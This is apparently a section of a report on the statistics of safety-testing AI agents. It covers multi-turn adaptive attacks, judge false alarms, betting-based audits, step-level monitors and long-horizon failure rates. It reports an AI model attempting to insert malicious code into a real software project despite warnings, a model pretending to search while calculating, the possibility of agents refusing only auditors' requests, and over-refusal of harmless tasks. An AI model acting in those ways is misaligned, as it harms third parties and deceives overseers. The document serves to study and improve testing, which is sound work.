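| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
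| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 35 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 7 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 | 11 | 51 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 14 | 22 | 29 | 16 | 62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 20 | 30 | 38 | 22 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 33 | 41 | 25 | 75 |
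| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 28 | 38 | 47 | 29 | 79 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 | 37 | 87 |

Unsafe results became more common with more turns for every model, and a one-turn test would have missed most of them. But if the different turn limits are comparable, GPT-4o's hazard fell from 5% at the first turn to about 2% per turn up to turn 8, and roughly 1% after that. The increase in unsafe results doesn't mean that the agents became more vulnerable as the conversation continued.

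Asif and colleagues also plotted 16 unsafe runs, and these failed later. None failed in the first four turns, half had failed by turn 11, and the last failed at turn 19. Yet about half of the unsafe results in the table occur with a limit of four turns. Attackers with few turns may make their harmful request sooner, or the 16 runs may be unrepresentative. Many of the attacks also open with ordinary requests, so the failures may come late only because the threat does.

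Comparison with a blind attacker, which doesn't see the model's replies, helps to separate learning from repetition. Seeing the replies raised the unsafe rate for all 13 models, including from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o. The rate rose by a larger factor for some of the safer models, mainly because a rate of 37% can't quadruple. The odds of an unsafe result rose by a factor of 2 to 3 for 12 of the models, and by about 4 for Opus 4.6.

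The paper gives no error bars for these figures. If each Opus 4.6 figure came from 200 runs, the counts would be 8 unsafe runs and 2, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time. The agreement across 13 models is much stronger evidence, although all 13 faced the same scenarios.

Part of the gap may also come from incoherent conversations, since a blind attacker can't answer an agent that asks for clarification. A better control would reuse messages that an adaptive attacker wrote in a different run against the same model. Those messages would show the same skill and variety but would respond to replies from the earlier run. They might still not fit the new conversation, so a tester should separately check how often the exchange breaks down.

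Asif and colleagues also measured how often runs ended in an unsafe action after the agent had first refused. The rate was 27% for GPT-4o, 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Some of the underlying figures are inconsistent, though. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 4% of hostile runs reportedly moved from a refusal to an unsafe action, but only 2% of hostile runs were unsafe. The figures for three other models have the same problem.

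An agent can also resist attacks by refusing too much. On harmless versions of the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 74%, while Llama-3.3-70B completed 98% and had only a slightly higher unsafe rate under attack.

### Fixed attacks and stronger searches

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that testing with fixed attacks can make a defence look much more secure than it is. The paper tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two defences against prompt injection, the attack success rate was as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% with an adaptive one.

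That study doesn't show how much of the increase came from learning. Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take, so they gave the attackers large budgets and chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence. A competition with more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on another. Calculating success rates from those counts would also require the number of failed attempts.

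An attack written for a particular target can also do worse than a fixed one. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) revises an attack over six rounds, with only each version's success rate as feedback. Against GPT-4o-mini protected by a filter called PIGuard, the fixed attack never succeeded, while the generated attack succeeded 28.0% of the time. But the fixed attack did better against some weaker defences, because the benchmark requires the final attack to differ from all the attacks the search started with. If one of those was already the best, AutoDojo can't submit it.

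A real attacker has no such rule and would use whichever attack works better. Testers should therefore also run the fixed attacks and report the number of cases in which at least one of the two succeeds.

The choice of adaptive attacker matters too. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive methods the same number of trials as AutoDojo. Against a defence called DataFilter, the best of the four succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the fixed attack and 33.4% for AutoDojo. A tester who used only the earlier methods might have concluded that adaptation made no difference.

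Which of two attack methods appears more successful can depend on how many attempts each is allowed. Nguyen and colleagues compared two methods on Vicuna, a small open model. The first succeeded on 64% of requests and the second on 32%, but the first could produce up to 25 responses per request and the second only one. When both were limited to five, the first succeeded on 16% and the second on 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first method could make, so the attempt limit may not explain the whole reversal. Publishing success rates at several attempt limits would show where one method overtakes the other.

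Reporting the best score found in a search also tends to overstate an attack's success rate. If an attacker tries six versions of an attack on the same 20 cases, and each has a true success rate of 20%, the best of the six will score about 32% on average, just by luck. The tester should run the chosen version again on new cases and report that result.

### False alarms add up

A judge that is accurate on single replies can be badly wrong about a long series of attempts. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and its errors are independent, then over 50 attempts it will flag at least one reply for 39.5% of requests, even if every reply is safe. If 50 attempts would really breach 20% of requests, the measured figure would be about 52%, because the judge would also flag 39.5% of the other 80%. Keeping false alarms to 5% of requests over 50 attempts would require an error rate of about 0.1% per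 reply.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the measured success rate depended heavily on the judge when they sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, a small, old model. With one reply per request, none of their three automatic judges recorded a success. With 100 replies per request, the success rate was 100% according to a check for common refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model with detailed criteria. An informal manual review put it at about 42%. Some of the replies that passed the refusal check were incoherent.

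Repetition produced harmful replies, but the refusal check more than doubled the apparent number of breached requests. If the attacker uses the judge's scores to choose its next attempt, the errors may also be worse than a calculation that assumes independence would predict, because the attacker can learn to fool the judge instead of the target.

If a test stops at the first flagged reply, a false alarm can also hide a real success that a later attempt would have produced. A person should check each flagged reply before the attack on that request ends, and the attempts should continue if the alarm was false. This requires much less reading than checking every reply. It won't catch successes that the judge misses, so people should also read a random sample of the unflagged replies.

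A judge that undercounts harm on average can still wrongly flag many safe scenarios when the adversary gets several attempts at each. Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 re-judge 178 attempts that Claude Haiku 4.5 had already judged, and the two models agreed on whether harm occurred in 92.1% of them. GPT-5.4 found harm in 11 attempts that Haiku had judged harmless, and no harm in 3 that Haiku had flagged. This suggests that Haiku undercounts harm in single attempts. But if GPT-5.4 was right, Haiku wrongly flagged 3 of 78 safe attempts, or 3.8%. If errors at that rate were independent, five attempts would produce at least one false flag in about 18% of scenarios where the agent stayed safe throughout. Three errors are too few to measure the rate well, so a tester who plans to allow many attempts needs to check the judge on far more safe replies.

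## Drawing conclusions when the tester chooses each next test

A tester who finds a failure will often try similar cases next and stop once the evidence looks strong enough. *CART* (2026), a framework for automated attacks on language models, automates this by learning from results while the test is running. Adapting tests in this way saves time and money, but it invalidates the usual p-values and error bars, which assume that the tester fixed the cases and the number of tests in advance.

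### Looking at the results too often

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a hypothesis, called the *null*, is true. Suppose the null is that an agent behaves safely at least 90% of the time, and its true rate is exactly 90%. A tester who runs 20 tests and then checks once for a p-value below 5% will wrongly reject the null 4.3% of the time. If the tester checks after every test and stops at the first p-value below 5%, the rate of wrong rejections rises to 9.1%. With no limit on the number of tests, the tester is certain to wrongly reject the null eventually.

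Statisticians have warned about this since at least the 1940s, and in 1954 Francis Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The practice remains common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals have the same weakness, because their guarantee holds only for a sample size planned in advance.

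Medical researchers solved part of the problem decades ago. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes McPherson's calculation that looking at the data ten times raises a 5% error rate to nearly 20%. He also calculated that requiring a p-value below 1.07% at each look brings the rate back to 5%. But researchers have to plan the number and timing of the looks in advance, which is hard for a tester who is following up leads.

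Choosing which cases to test can also bias the estimated failure rate. Suppose an agent fails on half of all refund requests, which make up 5% of its work, and on 1% of everything else. Its overall failure rate is about 3.5%. A tester who notices the weakness and spends half the tests on refunds will see failures in about 25% of all tests. Running more tests in the same proportions would narrow the error bar without bringing the estimate closer to 3.5%.

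### Testing by betting

Ramdas and colleagues describe a method that stays valid no matter how often the tester checks the results. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each test, bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true.

Suppose the null is that, given everything that has happened so far, the agent has at least a 90% chance of behaving safely on whatever the tester tries next. The tester suspects that the true figure is 70%. The natural bet multiplies the money by the probability of the result if the tester is right, divided by its probability if the agent is safe 90% of the time. A failure multiplies the money by 0.30/0.10 = 3, and a safe result multiplies it by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. If the agent is safe exactly 90% of the time, the expected multiplier is

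0.10 × (0.30/0.10) + 0.90 × (0.70/0.90) = 1

so the tester breaks even on average. If the agent is safer than that, the tester loses money on average. Four tests might go like this:

| Test | Result | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 3 | $3 |
| 2 | Failure | 3 | $9 |
| 3 | Safe | 0.78 | $7 |
| 4 | Failure | 3 | $21 |

A large sum is evidence against the null, because nobody can expect to profit from these bets if the null is true. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, under the null, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α, a result now called *Ville's inequality*. For an error rate of 5% the threshold is $20, so the tester can reject the null after the fourth test.

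To prove this, suppose the tester stops betting once the money reaches $20. No bet has a positive expected profit under the null, so the expected amount at the end is still at most $1. The amount can never be negative, so if the chance of reaching $20 were more than 5%, the expected amount would be more than 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is impossible.

The tester's money is an *e-process*, a running score that is never negative and whose expected value under the null is at most 1 no matter when the tester stops. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) define an *e-value* as the same kind of score for a single set of data. The tester can use past results to choose the next case and bet and to decide whether to continue, but must place each bet before seeing its result.

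This freedom makes the test less sensitive. If the tester had planned exactly four tests, three failures would give a p-value of 0.4%, while the e-process supports an error rate no lower than 1/21, or 4.8%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the 1/α threshold is stricter than necessary when the number of tests is limited. In this example, the chance of wrongly reaching $20 within 20 tests is about 2%, compared with 9.1% for the tester who kept checking p-values.

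The order of the failures also affects the conclusion. If ten safe results followed the four tests above, the record would show three failures in 14 tests and the money would fall from $21 to $1.70. The tester could still reject the null, because Ville's inequality covers the highest amount ever reached. If the agent had instead behaved safely 11 times and then failed three times, the money would also have ended at $1.70, but the tester could not reject the null because it would never have reached $20.

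### Choosing the bet

A bet on 70% works well if the agent is safe about 70% of the time. The money then typically grows by about 17% per test and reaches $20 after a little over 20 tests. If the agent is safe 80% of the time, the money grows by only about 2% per test and takes roughly 160 tests to reach $20. At 85%, it typically shrinks, even though the null hypothesis is false.

Betting on a safety rate of zero would be worse, because a single safe result would lose all the money and no number of later failures could recover it.

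Testers can avoid relying on one guess by updating the bet as results come in, or by splitting the money between several bets. Splitting also helps when it takes a while to find a weakness. Suppose the tester decides in advance to start betting half the money at test 1 and the other half at test 12. After 11 safe results and then four failures, the total is $43, compared with $5 if the tester had bet everything from the start.

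### The model's null and the auditor's null

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use these bets to audit AI systems. They define a *failure mode* as a group of cases that makes up at least a set share of use (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score falls below a required standard. At each test, the auditor chooses a group, draws a random case from it and bets on the result.

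The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists. If this is true, every group the auditor could choose meets the standard, so no way of choosing groups makes the bets profitable. Rejecting this null shows that the system has a failure mode, but not exactly where it is or how bad it is.

The *auditor's null* is that the auditor will find a failure mode within a budget of m tests and choose only groups below the standard from then on. To test it, the auditor bets on good results instead of bad ones. These bets have to wait until test m because, if m is 40, an auditor who has found nothing by test 39 might still find a failure mode at test 40. Zhou and colleagues prove that before test m, no valid statistical test of this null can have a higher chance of correctly rejecting it than its permitted chance of wrongly rejecting it.

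One or both of the nulls must be false, so the auditor can test each at 5% without correcting for running two tests. The system can still pass the audit if it has a failure mode that the auditor never finds.

The nulls become complements, meaning that exactly one is true, only if the auditor is certain to find any failure mode eventually and the budget grows without limit. An auditor can meet the first condition by sampling at random from all cases and fitting a model of where the system does badly, but no real audit has an unlimited budget. Passing the system means rejecting the auditor's null, which shows only that at least one group chosen from test m onwards met the standard.

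### Twenty observations

Zhou and colleagues' main experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated answers. The simulated model was at least 85% accurate in biology and physics but worse in chemistry, where its accuracy ranged from 25–40% in the most severe version to 60–77% in the mildest. The required accuracy was 85%, the auditor's budget was 40 tests, and each audit could run to 250. The researchers repeated every condition 100 times.

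An auditor that already knew where the weakness was could reject the model's null hypothesis after 15 to 25 observations. The paper's claim that audits can sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations is based on this best case. A more realistic auditor had to use the text of the questions and the results so far to learn which questions the model would get wrong. It found failure modes most often when it updated its bets as it learned and spread them over many possible starting times.

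Auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance often passed flawed models. They also passed good models after far fewer observations than the learning auditors needed. A quick pass may therefore mean only that the auditor was weak.

The other main experiment used real output from a language model that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. Across 28 categories, the model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% in individual categories, and 11 fell below the standard of 83%. The learning auditor was not given the categories' scores, but it came to test the least accurate ones most often. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it was −0.84.

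Real audits should keep the random draw within each group. An auditor who instead picks the hardest case could reject the null for a system that has no failure mode of the required size. The paper's appendix describes an auditor that does nearly this, selecting the question with the lowest predicted score. This was harmless in the simulation because a model with no failure mode had at least 85% accuracy on every question.

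The standards in these experiments are low for a safety evaluation. With a higher standard, the tester needs fewer failures to demonstrate a failure mode, but the system needs more safe results to pass. If the null hypothesis is that the system is safe at least 99.9% of the time and the tester bets that it is safe 99% of the time, failures in the first two tests turn $1 into $100. To pass the same standard, the system would need at least 2,995 safe results in a row from test m onwards.

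### Systems that remember earlier tests

Zhou and colleagues assume that the score on a case depends only on the case and on chance, which is false for an agent that keeps notes between conversations. Suppose a new agent is safe 95% of the time in every group, but a few hostile requests leave notes in its memory that lower that rate to 70%. The auditor will probably reject the model's null hypothesis, even though a new user would get an agent with no failure mode.

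The null hypothesis in the four-test example allows for memory because it concerns the next test given all the earlier ones. Reaching $20 is still valid evidence that the agent's chance of behaving safely was below 90% at some point in that sequence. It doesn't show whether the agent started out that way or became unsafe because of the testing.

An agent's memory of earlier tests undermines a pass more than a failure, because the agent might learn to recognise the auditor's requests and refuse them while remaining unsafe with everybody else. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that if the failure rate can change arbitrarily between tests, no rule can determine when it is safe to stop testing, because past results carry no information about the next one.

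To find out how an agent treats new users, a tester should clear its memory before every test. If the agent will keep its memory in deployment, each sequence of tests counts as one trial, as an adaptive attacker's campaign does. The tester therefore needs many sequences.

### Stopping the search for new kinds of failure

Li and colleagues show that a tester can stop if the quantity being estimated can only fall. They estimate the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. A kind is no longer new once the tester has seen it, so this chance never rises, and an upper limit that was correct earlier stays correct. The tester bets that the chance is below some level and stops once the bet has made enough money to support that claim.

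The researchers tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, after sorting the failures into 538 kinds. The upper limit stayed correct through the first 3,000 sessions in 97.3% of 1,000 simulated test campaigns, against a target of 95%. But the method needs many sessions, an average of 3,045 to show that fewer than one in ten would contain a new kind of failure. Using a language model for most of the labelling cut the number of fully checked sessions to 896 but raised the total to 8,943. The limit also doesn't account for severity, so a very rare and catastrophic failure could remain undiscovered.

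Testers can favour some tasks over others in this method, but only if they know how much more or less likely each task was to appear in the test than in real use. They can also use this knowledge to estimate an average.

### Random sampling from a fixed pool

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 requests, half of which look risky, and the tester is three times as likely to pick a risky one. The agent fails on 20% of the risky requests and 2% of the others, so its true failure rate is 11%. The raw rate in the test would be 15.5%. Multiplying each risky result by 2/3 and each of the others by 2 corrects for the uneven sampling:

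(0.75 × 20% × 2/3) + (0.25 × 2% × 2) = 11%

*CELEUS* (2026) combines this weighting with predicted results for the cases the tester has not run. It then runs a separate betting game against every possible value of the average. The values whose games have not reached the threshold form a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true value. The tester can therefore keep checking the interval and stop when it is narrow enough. In the paper's experiments, *CELEUS* reached the target width with 54% to 62% fewer tests than other methods.

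These intervals describe the pool, and *CELEUS* adds a margin to cover the wider population the pool came from. If half of a 5% error rate goes to this margin, the margin for a pool of 1,000 cases is 4.7 percentage points on each side, even if the tester runs every case. That margin is too wide to confirm a failure rate of 1%.

In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) use the records of earlier models to predict which questions a new model will get right, then choose the questions that should narrow the interval fastest. But choosing every question with equal probability sometimes worked better. A question with a very small chance of selection gets a very large weight, which forces the tester to make smaller bets and slows the process. Inaccurate predictions also slow it.

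In both methods, testing one case must not change the system's behaviour on the others. An agent with memory breaks this assumption as well.

### Alarms within a run

An e-process can also monitor a single run. In *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), the null hypothesis is that the agent will reach a correct answer. A separate model scores the run after each step. The evidence at any step is the probability of the scores so far among failed runs, divided by their probability among successful runs. If the evidence passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and can stop the agent.

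The monitor has to estimate the two probabilities from past runs, and Ville's inequality does not apply exactly to estimates. In the experiments, a variant of the 1/α threshold produced more false alarms than its limit allowed on two of three datasets. Sadhuka and colleagues instead set the threshold using the highest evidence reached in each of a separate set of successful runs. With their settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 such runs, and a 1% limit at least 765.

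On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, the monitor caught 78% of failing runs and raised false alarms in 31% of successful ones, within its false-alarm limit of 40%. The raw scores caught 84% but raised false alarms in 60%. On maths problems with a limit of 30%, the monitor detected failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the alternatives took at least 6.8. These limits are very loose, since a company would probably switch off a monitor that stopped 30% of its successful runs.

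Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found that a simpler monitor can do about as well as *E-valuator*. It raises an alarm when any step's score falls below one fixed threshold, which they also set using past runs. They tested it on maths problems, on single harmful exchanges and on conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. The simpler monitor raised alarms earlier than *E-valuator*, but *E-valuator* caught more of the incorrect maths solutions. The average delays leave out the unsafe runs that each monitor missed, so a monitor that catches only the obvious failures can look fast. The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of monitor. With a scoring model trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all of the harmful exchanges, but with a general-purpose one they caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations.

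Both kinds of monitor also need past runs that are exchangeable with the new ones. If the past runs were short and the agent now works for days, a safe run has many more steps at which it could trigger a false alarm, so the guaranteed limit no longer holds.

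## Planning and reporting tests for longer deployments

A company may run an agent for much longer than anyone has tested it. Suppose the agent has a 0.1% chance of a first unsafe action at each of its first 50 steps and a 0.5% chance at every later step. A tester who runs 50-step episodes will see about 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, of them fail. Extending that hazard to 200 steps predicts that 18% will fail. The true figure is

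1 − (0.999⁵⁰ × 0.995¹⁵⁰) = 55%

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports a real example of a short test that misses later failures. An agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to look up each one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of two and four links, 87% of the time on chains of eight, and 13% of the time on chains of sixteen. The published percentages suggest 15 runs per length. Fifteen successes in 15 runs rule out a failure rate above about 18% on four-link chains, so if the hazard were constant, the agent should have succeeded at least 45% of the time on chains of sixteen. The agent failed to complete an artificial task rather than acting unsafely, but a short safety test could miss later failures in the same way.

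### Weighting by the lengths expected in use

Most deployments include jobs of different lengths. With the hazards above, a company could forecast its overall failure rate like this:

| Length of job | Share of jobs | Chance of failure | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 70% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 100 steps | 20% | 26.0% | 5.2% |
| 200 steps | 10% | 55.2% | 5.5% |
| All jobs | 100% | | 12.1% |

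The average job lasts 54 steps, and a job of that length has only a 6.8% chance of failure. But the longest tenth of the jobs causes nearly half of the failures, so the company needs the whole distribution of job lengths to forecast failures. If the agent decides when to finish, the forecast should use cumulative incidence, which allows for episodes that end early.

The forecast also relies on the prefix assumption, which here means that step 30 is equally risky in a 50-step job and a 200-step job. This assumption failed in Zhao's experiments. In one of them, the 24-step and 48-step versions had almost the same success rate up to step 6 and differed by 2 percentage points at step 18, but by step 24 the gap was 12.8 points. Hazard estimates from near the end of a short test may therefore be the least reliable ones to apply to a longer job.

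The effect was spread across many problems. In Zhao's first experiment, 65 of 100 problems had a higher success rate in the short version, 17 in the long version, and 18 tied. If length made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a million experiments.

### Where to spend 10,000 steps

A budget of 10,000 steps pays for 1,000 episodes of 10 steps or 100 episodes of 100 steps. With the same hazards, the expected numbers of failures are:

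| | 1,000 short episodes | 100 long episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in steps 1–10 | 10 | 1 |
| Failures in steps 11–50 | not tested | 4 |
| Failures in steps 51–100 | not tested | 21 |

The short episodes measure the early risk much better. Ten failures in 1,000 short episodes give a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8% for the first ten steps, while one failure in 100 long episodes gives 0.03% to 5.4%. The short episodes can also cover ten times as many tasks. But only the long episodes show the later rise in risk. About 95 of them would reach step 51, and 21 failures among those 95 would give an interval of roughly 15% to 31% for the next 50 steps.

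If the goal is one overall failure rate, a classical sampling rule divides the budget between kinds of job. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, gives a version that allows for cost, in which the number of episodes of each kind is proportional to

qσ/√c

where q is the share of jobs of that kind, σ is the standard deviation of their outcomes and c is the cost of one episode. For the company above, 10,000 steps would pay for 108 jobs of 20 steps, 43 of 100 steps and 17 of 200 steps. Sampling jobs in the proportions in which they occur would give about 130, 37 and 18. Both plans have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and proportional sampling doesn't require guessing the failure rates in advance.

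Neither plan measures the late hazard well, because only about 13 episodes would still be running without a failure after step 100. A tester who needs that hazard should run more of the long jobs, then weight the results by how common each kind of job is in real use.

### When nothing fails late in the run

Suppose 100 independent episodes go through the last phase of a test and none fails there. At 95% confidence, this rules out a failure risk much above 3% in that phase. Thousands of episodes that stopped earlier would not lower this limit. If only a fifth of episodes reach the last phase, the tester has to start about 500 to get 100 there.

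If the 100 exposures are single steps instead of whole phases, the limit is 3% per step, so the risk over 150 steps could be as high as 99%.

Even a 3% limit for the whole phase would allow 300 failures in 10,000 long jobs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a test can miss failures just because the deployment is much larger, even when both receive the same kinds of request.

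### Four turns or ten

In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured how many failures a test can miss when it limits the number of turns. In their benchmark, a language model plays a user who presses an agent to overstep its authority, for example by closing a building permit before a required fire inspection. They ran 180 scenarios twice, once with a limit of 4 turns and once with a limit of 10. They divided the scenarios among five models and used the same model for both runs of each scenario.

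| Kind of risk | Scenarios | Unsafe within 4 turns | Unsafe within 10 turns | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 78 (43.3%) | 89 (49.4%) | 0.035 |
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 28 (80.0%) | 0.031 |
| Objective drift | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 22 (62.9%) | 1.000 |
| The other 14 kinds | 110 | 34 (30.9%) | 39 (35.5%) | not reported |

Long-horizon instability means the agent becomes unreliable over many steps, and objective drift means it gradually abandons its original goal. The p-values come from an exact McNemar test, which excludes scenarios with the same outcome both times and checks whether the rest split as evenly as coin tosses would. The overall p-value implies that 17 scenarios changed from safe to unsafe and 6 from unsafe to safe. Scenarios could change to safe because the ten-turn episodes were new runs rather than continuations.

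Jia and colleagues included extra scenarios for long-horizon instability and objective drift because they expected those risks to depend on length. These two categories make up 70 of the 180 scenarios. Giving all 16 categories equal weight would change the overall figures to roughly 35% and 40%, so the oversampling inflates the level of risk more than the increase between them. It affects the significance test more, because all six changes in long-horizon instability were towards unsafe behaviour. In the other categories, 11 scenarios became unsafe and 6 became safe, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that tests limited to four turns miss some long-horizon instability, but weak evidence about the other risks.

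Extrapolating from the short test would have overestimated the failure rate, the opposite of the error in the 50-step example. If the average hazard over the first four turns had continued, 76% of the episodes would have been unsafe by turn 10, compared with the actual 49%. Some episodes ended naturally before the limit, and the scenarios that were still safe after four turns were probably easier for the agents. The judge model's accuracy may also vary with episode length. Human labels matched its labels in 78% of comparisons, but these covered only four-turn episodes.

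### Starting from saved late states

Testers can avoid repeating the first 150 steps of a long job by saving the agent's state at step 150 and starting several continuations from it. In *RippleCP* (2026), saving a coding agent's files and transcript took about 4 seconds on average and restoring them took about 10, but running programs were lost. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a method that also preserves running programs, including a browser's memory, but closes network connections. The method's checks can't guarantee that a restored run will behave exactly like the original.

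Testers can save steps by starting several continuations from one run. Observing 100 runs from step 150 to step 200 takes up to 20,000 steps if every run starts from the beginning, but 8,000 if 20 runs go to step 150 and each has five continuations. However, continuations from the same state inherit the same files, plans and mistakes, so their outcomes tend to agree. *SIPO* (2026) measured this agreement among search agents answering questions. The correlation between runs with a shared beginning rose from 0.39 for the earliest branching points to 0.59 for the latest, though the intervals overlap.

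With a correlation of 0.59, the design-effect formula makes five continuations worth about 1.5 independent runs, so the 100 continuations would be worth about 30. The same 8,000 steps would have paid for 40 complete runs, which makes the shortcut a waste of money. At a correlation of 0.1, the 100 continuations would be worth about 71 independent runs, and the shortcut would be a good one. If reaching a state costs a, each continuation costs b, and the correlation is ρ, the best number of continuations per state is

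√((a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

This is between 1 and 2 in the first case and about 5 in the second. The correlations in *SIPO* are for correct answers. Correlations for rare unsafe actions may be quite different, so a tester should estimate those in a small pilot.

For conclusions about the agent in general, adding continuations from the same state soon stops helping. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculates that with a correlation of 0.2, 500 runs from one starting point are worth only about 5 independent ones. If the tester only wants to know what happens from that particular state, 500 independent continuations count as 500 trials. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the average over continuations is unbiased in this case if the state is restored correctly.

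### Which states to save

Wang and colleagues define the hazard at a late step as an average over all histories that survive to that step. To estimate it, a tester should choose the step in advance, save every run that reaches it without a failure (or a random sample of those runs), and start the same number of continuations from each saved run. Picking the most alarming runs would overestimate the hazard.

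Investigators sometimes have good reason to restart a run from an alarming point. In July 2026, during a hacking test at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real person's software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run just before the model submitted the code, using a summary of the run's history, simulated tools and a limit of 50 more turns. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even when the researchers added 16 pieces of evidence that the target was real and outside the test. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

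These results show how the model behaves once it is about to attack, but not how often it reaches that point. If one run in 1,000 reached it and every such run went on to attack, the overall attack rate would be 0.1%.

Fixed histories are also useful for comparing models. *AURA-Eval* (2026) has every model continue from the same record, which leads up to a dangerous decision, so differences in earlier behaviour don't affect the comparison. But a model might rarely get into that situation on its own, so its score there doesn't predict its failure rate in use.

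Choosing states at random from real use gives better forecasts than choosing prompts that have caused trouble before. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Testing with prompts that had caused trouble before predicted it 54% of the time for the same categories. The researchers sampled individual turns, so a 50-turn conversation had 50 times as many chances of selection as a one-turn conversation. This works for estimating the failure rate per reply, but estimating the rate per conversation would need different weights.

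The forecasts could still be far off. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, and estimate that a perfect replay would have reduced the worst error from 21-fold to about 2.5-fold. Testers who restart agents from saved states should therefore compare some of the continuations with uninterrupted runs.

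### A results table

The table below reports an invented test of 400 episodes, each on a different task and limited to 200 steps. The failure is the first unsafe action the agent carries out, and it ends the episode.

| | Steps 1–50 | Steps 51–100 | Steps 101–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes at risk at the start | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Steps taken | 15,000 | 7,400 | 5,200 |
| First unsafe actions | 16 | 20 | 28 |
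| Finished the task | 180 | 76 | 60 |
| Stopped by a technical fault | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reached the step limit | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Hazard per step (95% interval) | 0.11% (0.06–0.17%) | 0.27% (0.17–0.42%) | 0.54% (0.36–0.78%) |
| Cumulative incidence | 4.0% | 9.1% | 16.5% |

A plain count would give 64 failures in 400 episodes, or 16%. That is close to the final cumulative incidence because technical faults stopped few episodes. The table also shows that the hazard per step was about five times as high in the last phase as in the first. The company can apply these hazards to a new mix of job lengths, which it couldn't do with the 16% alone. The rows for finished and stopped episodes show why the number at risk fell, and whether an agent looks safe only because it often crashes.

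The simple intervals for the hazards are adequate here because each episode contributes at most one failure. If the tester counts repeated failures, they should compute the intervals by resampling whole episodes, or whole groups of episodes if several share a task or a saved state. For a test with an attacker, the report should also give the number of attempts allowed, whether the attacker saw the replies, and the success rate at several attempt limits.

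### Cost and thin data

Recording the step at which each failure occurs adds little to the cost of a test, because the step is normally in the log already. Evaluators can also reduce the cost of long tests by running one long set of episodes instead of separate short and long sets. Jia and colleagues' two sets could have taken up to 2,520 turns. A single set with a ten-turn limit would have taken at most 1,800 and shown which episodes were already unsafe by turn 4, provided that the limit didn't change how the agent or the simulated user behaved.

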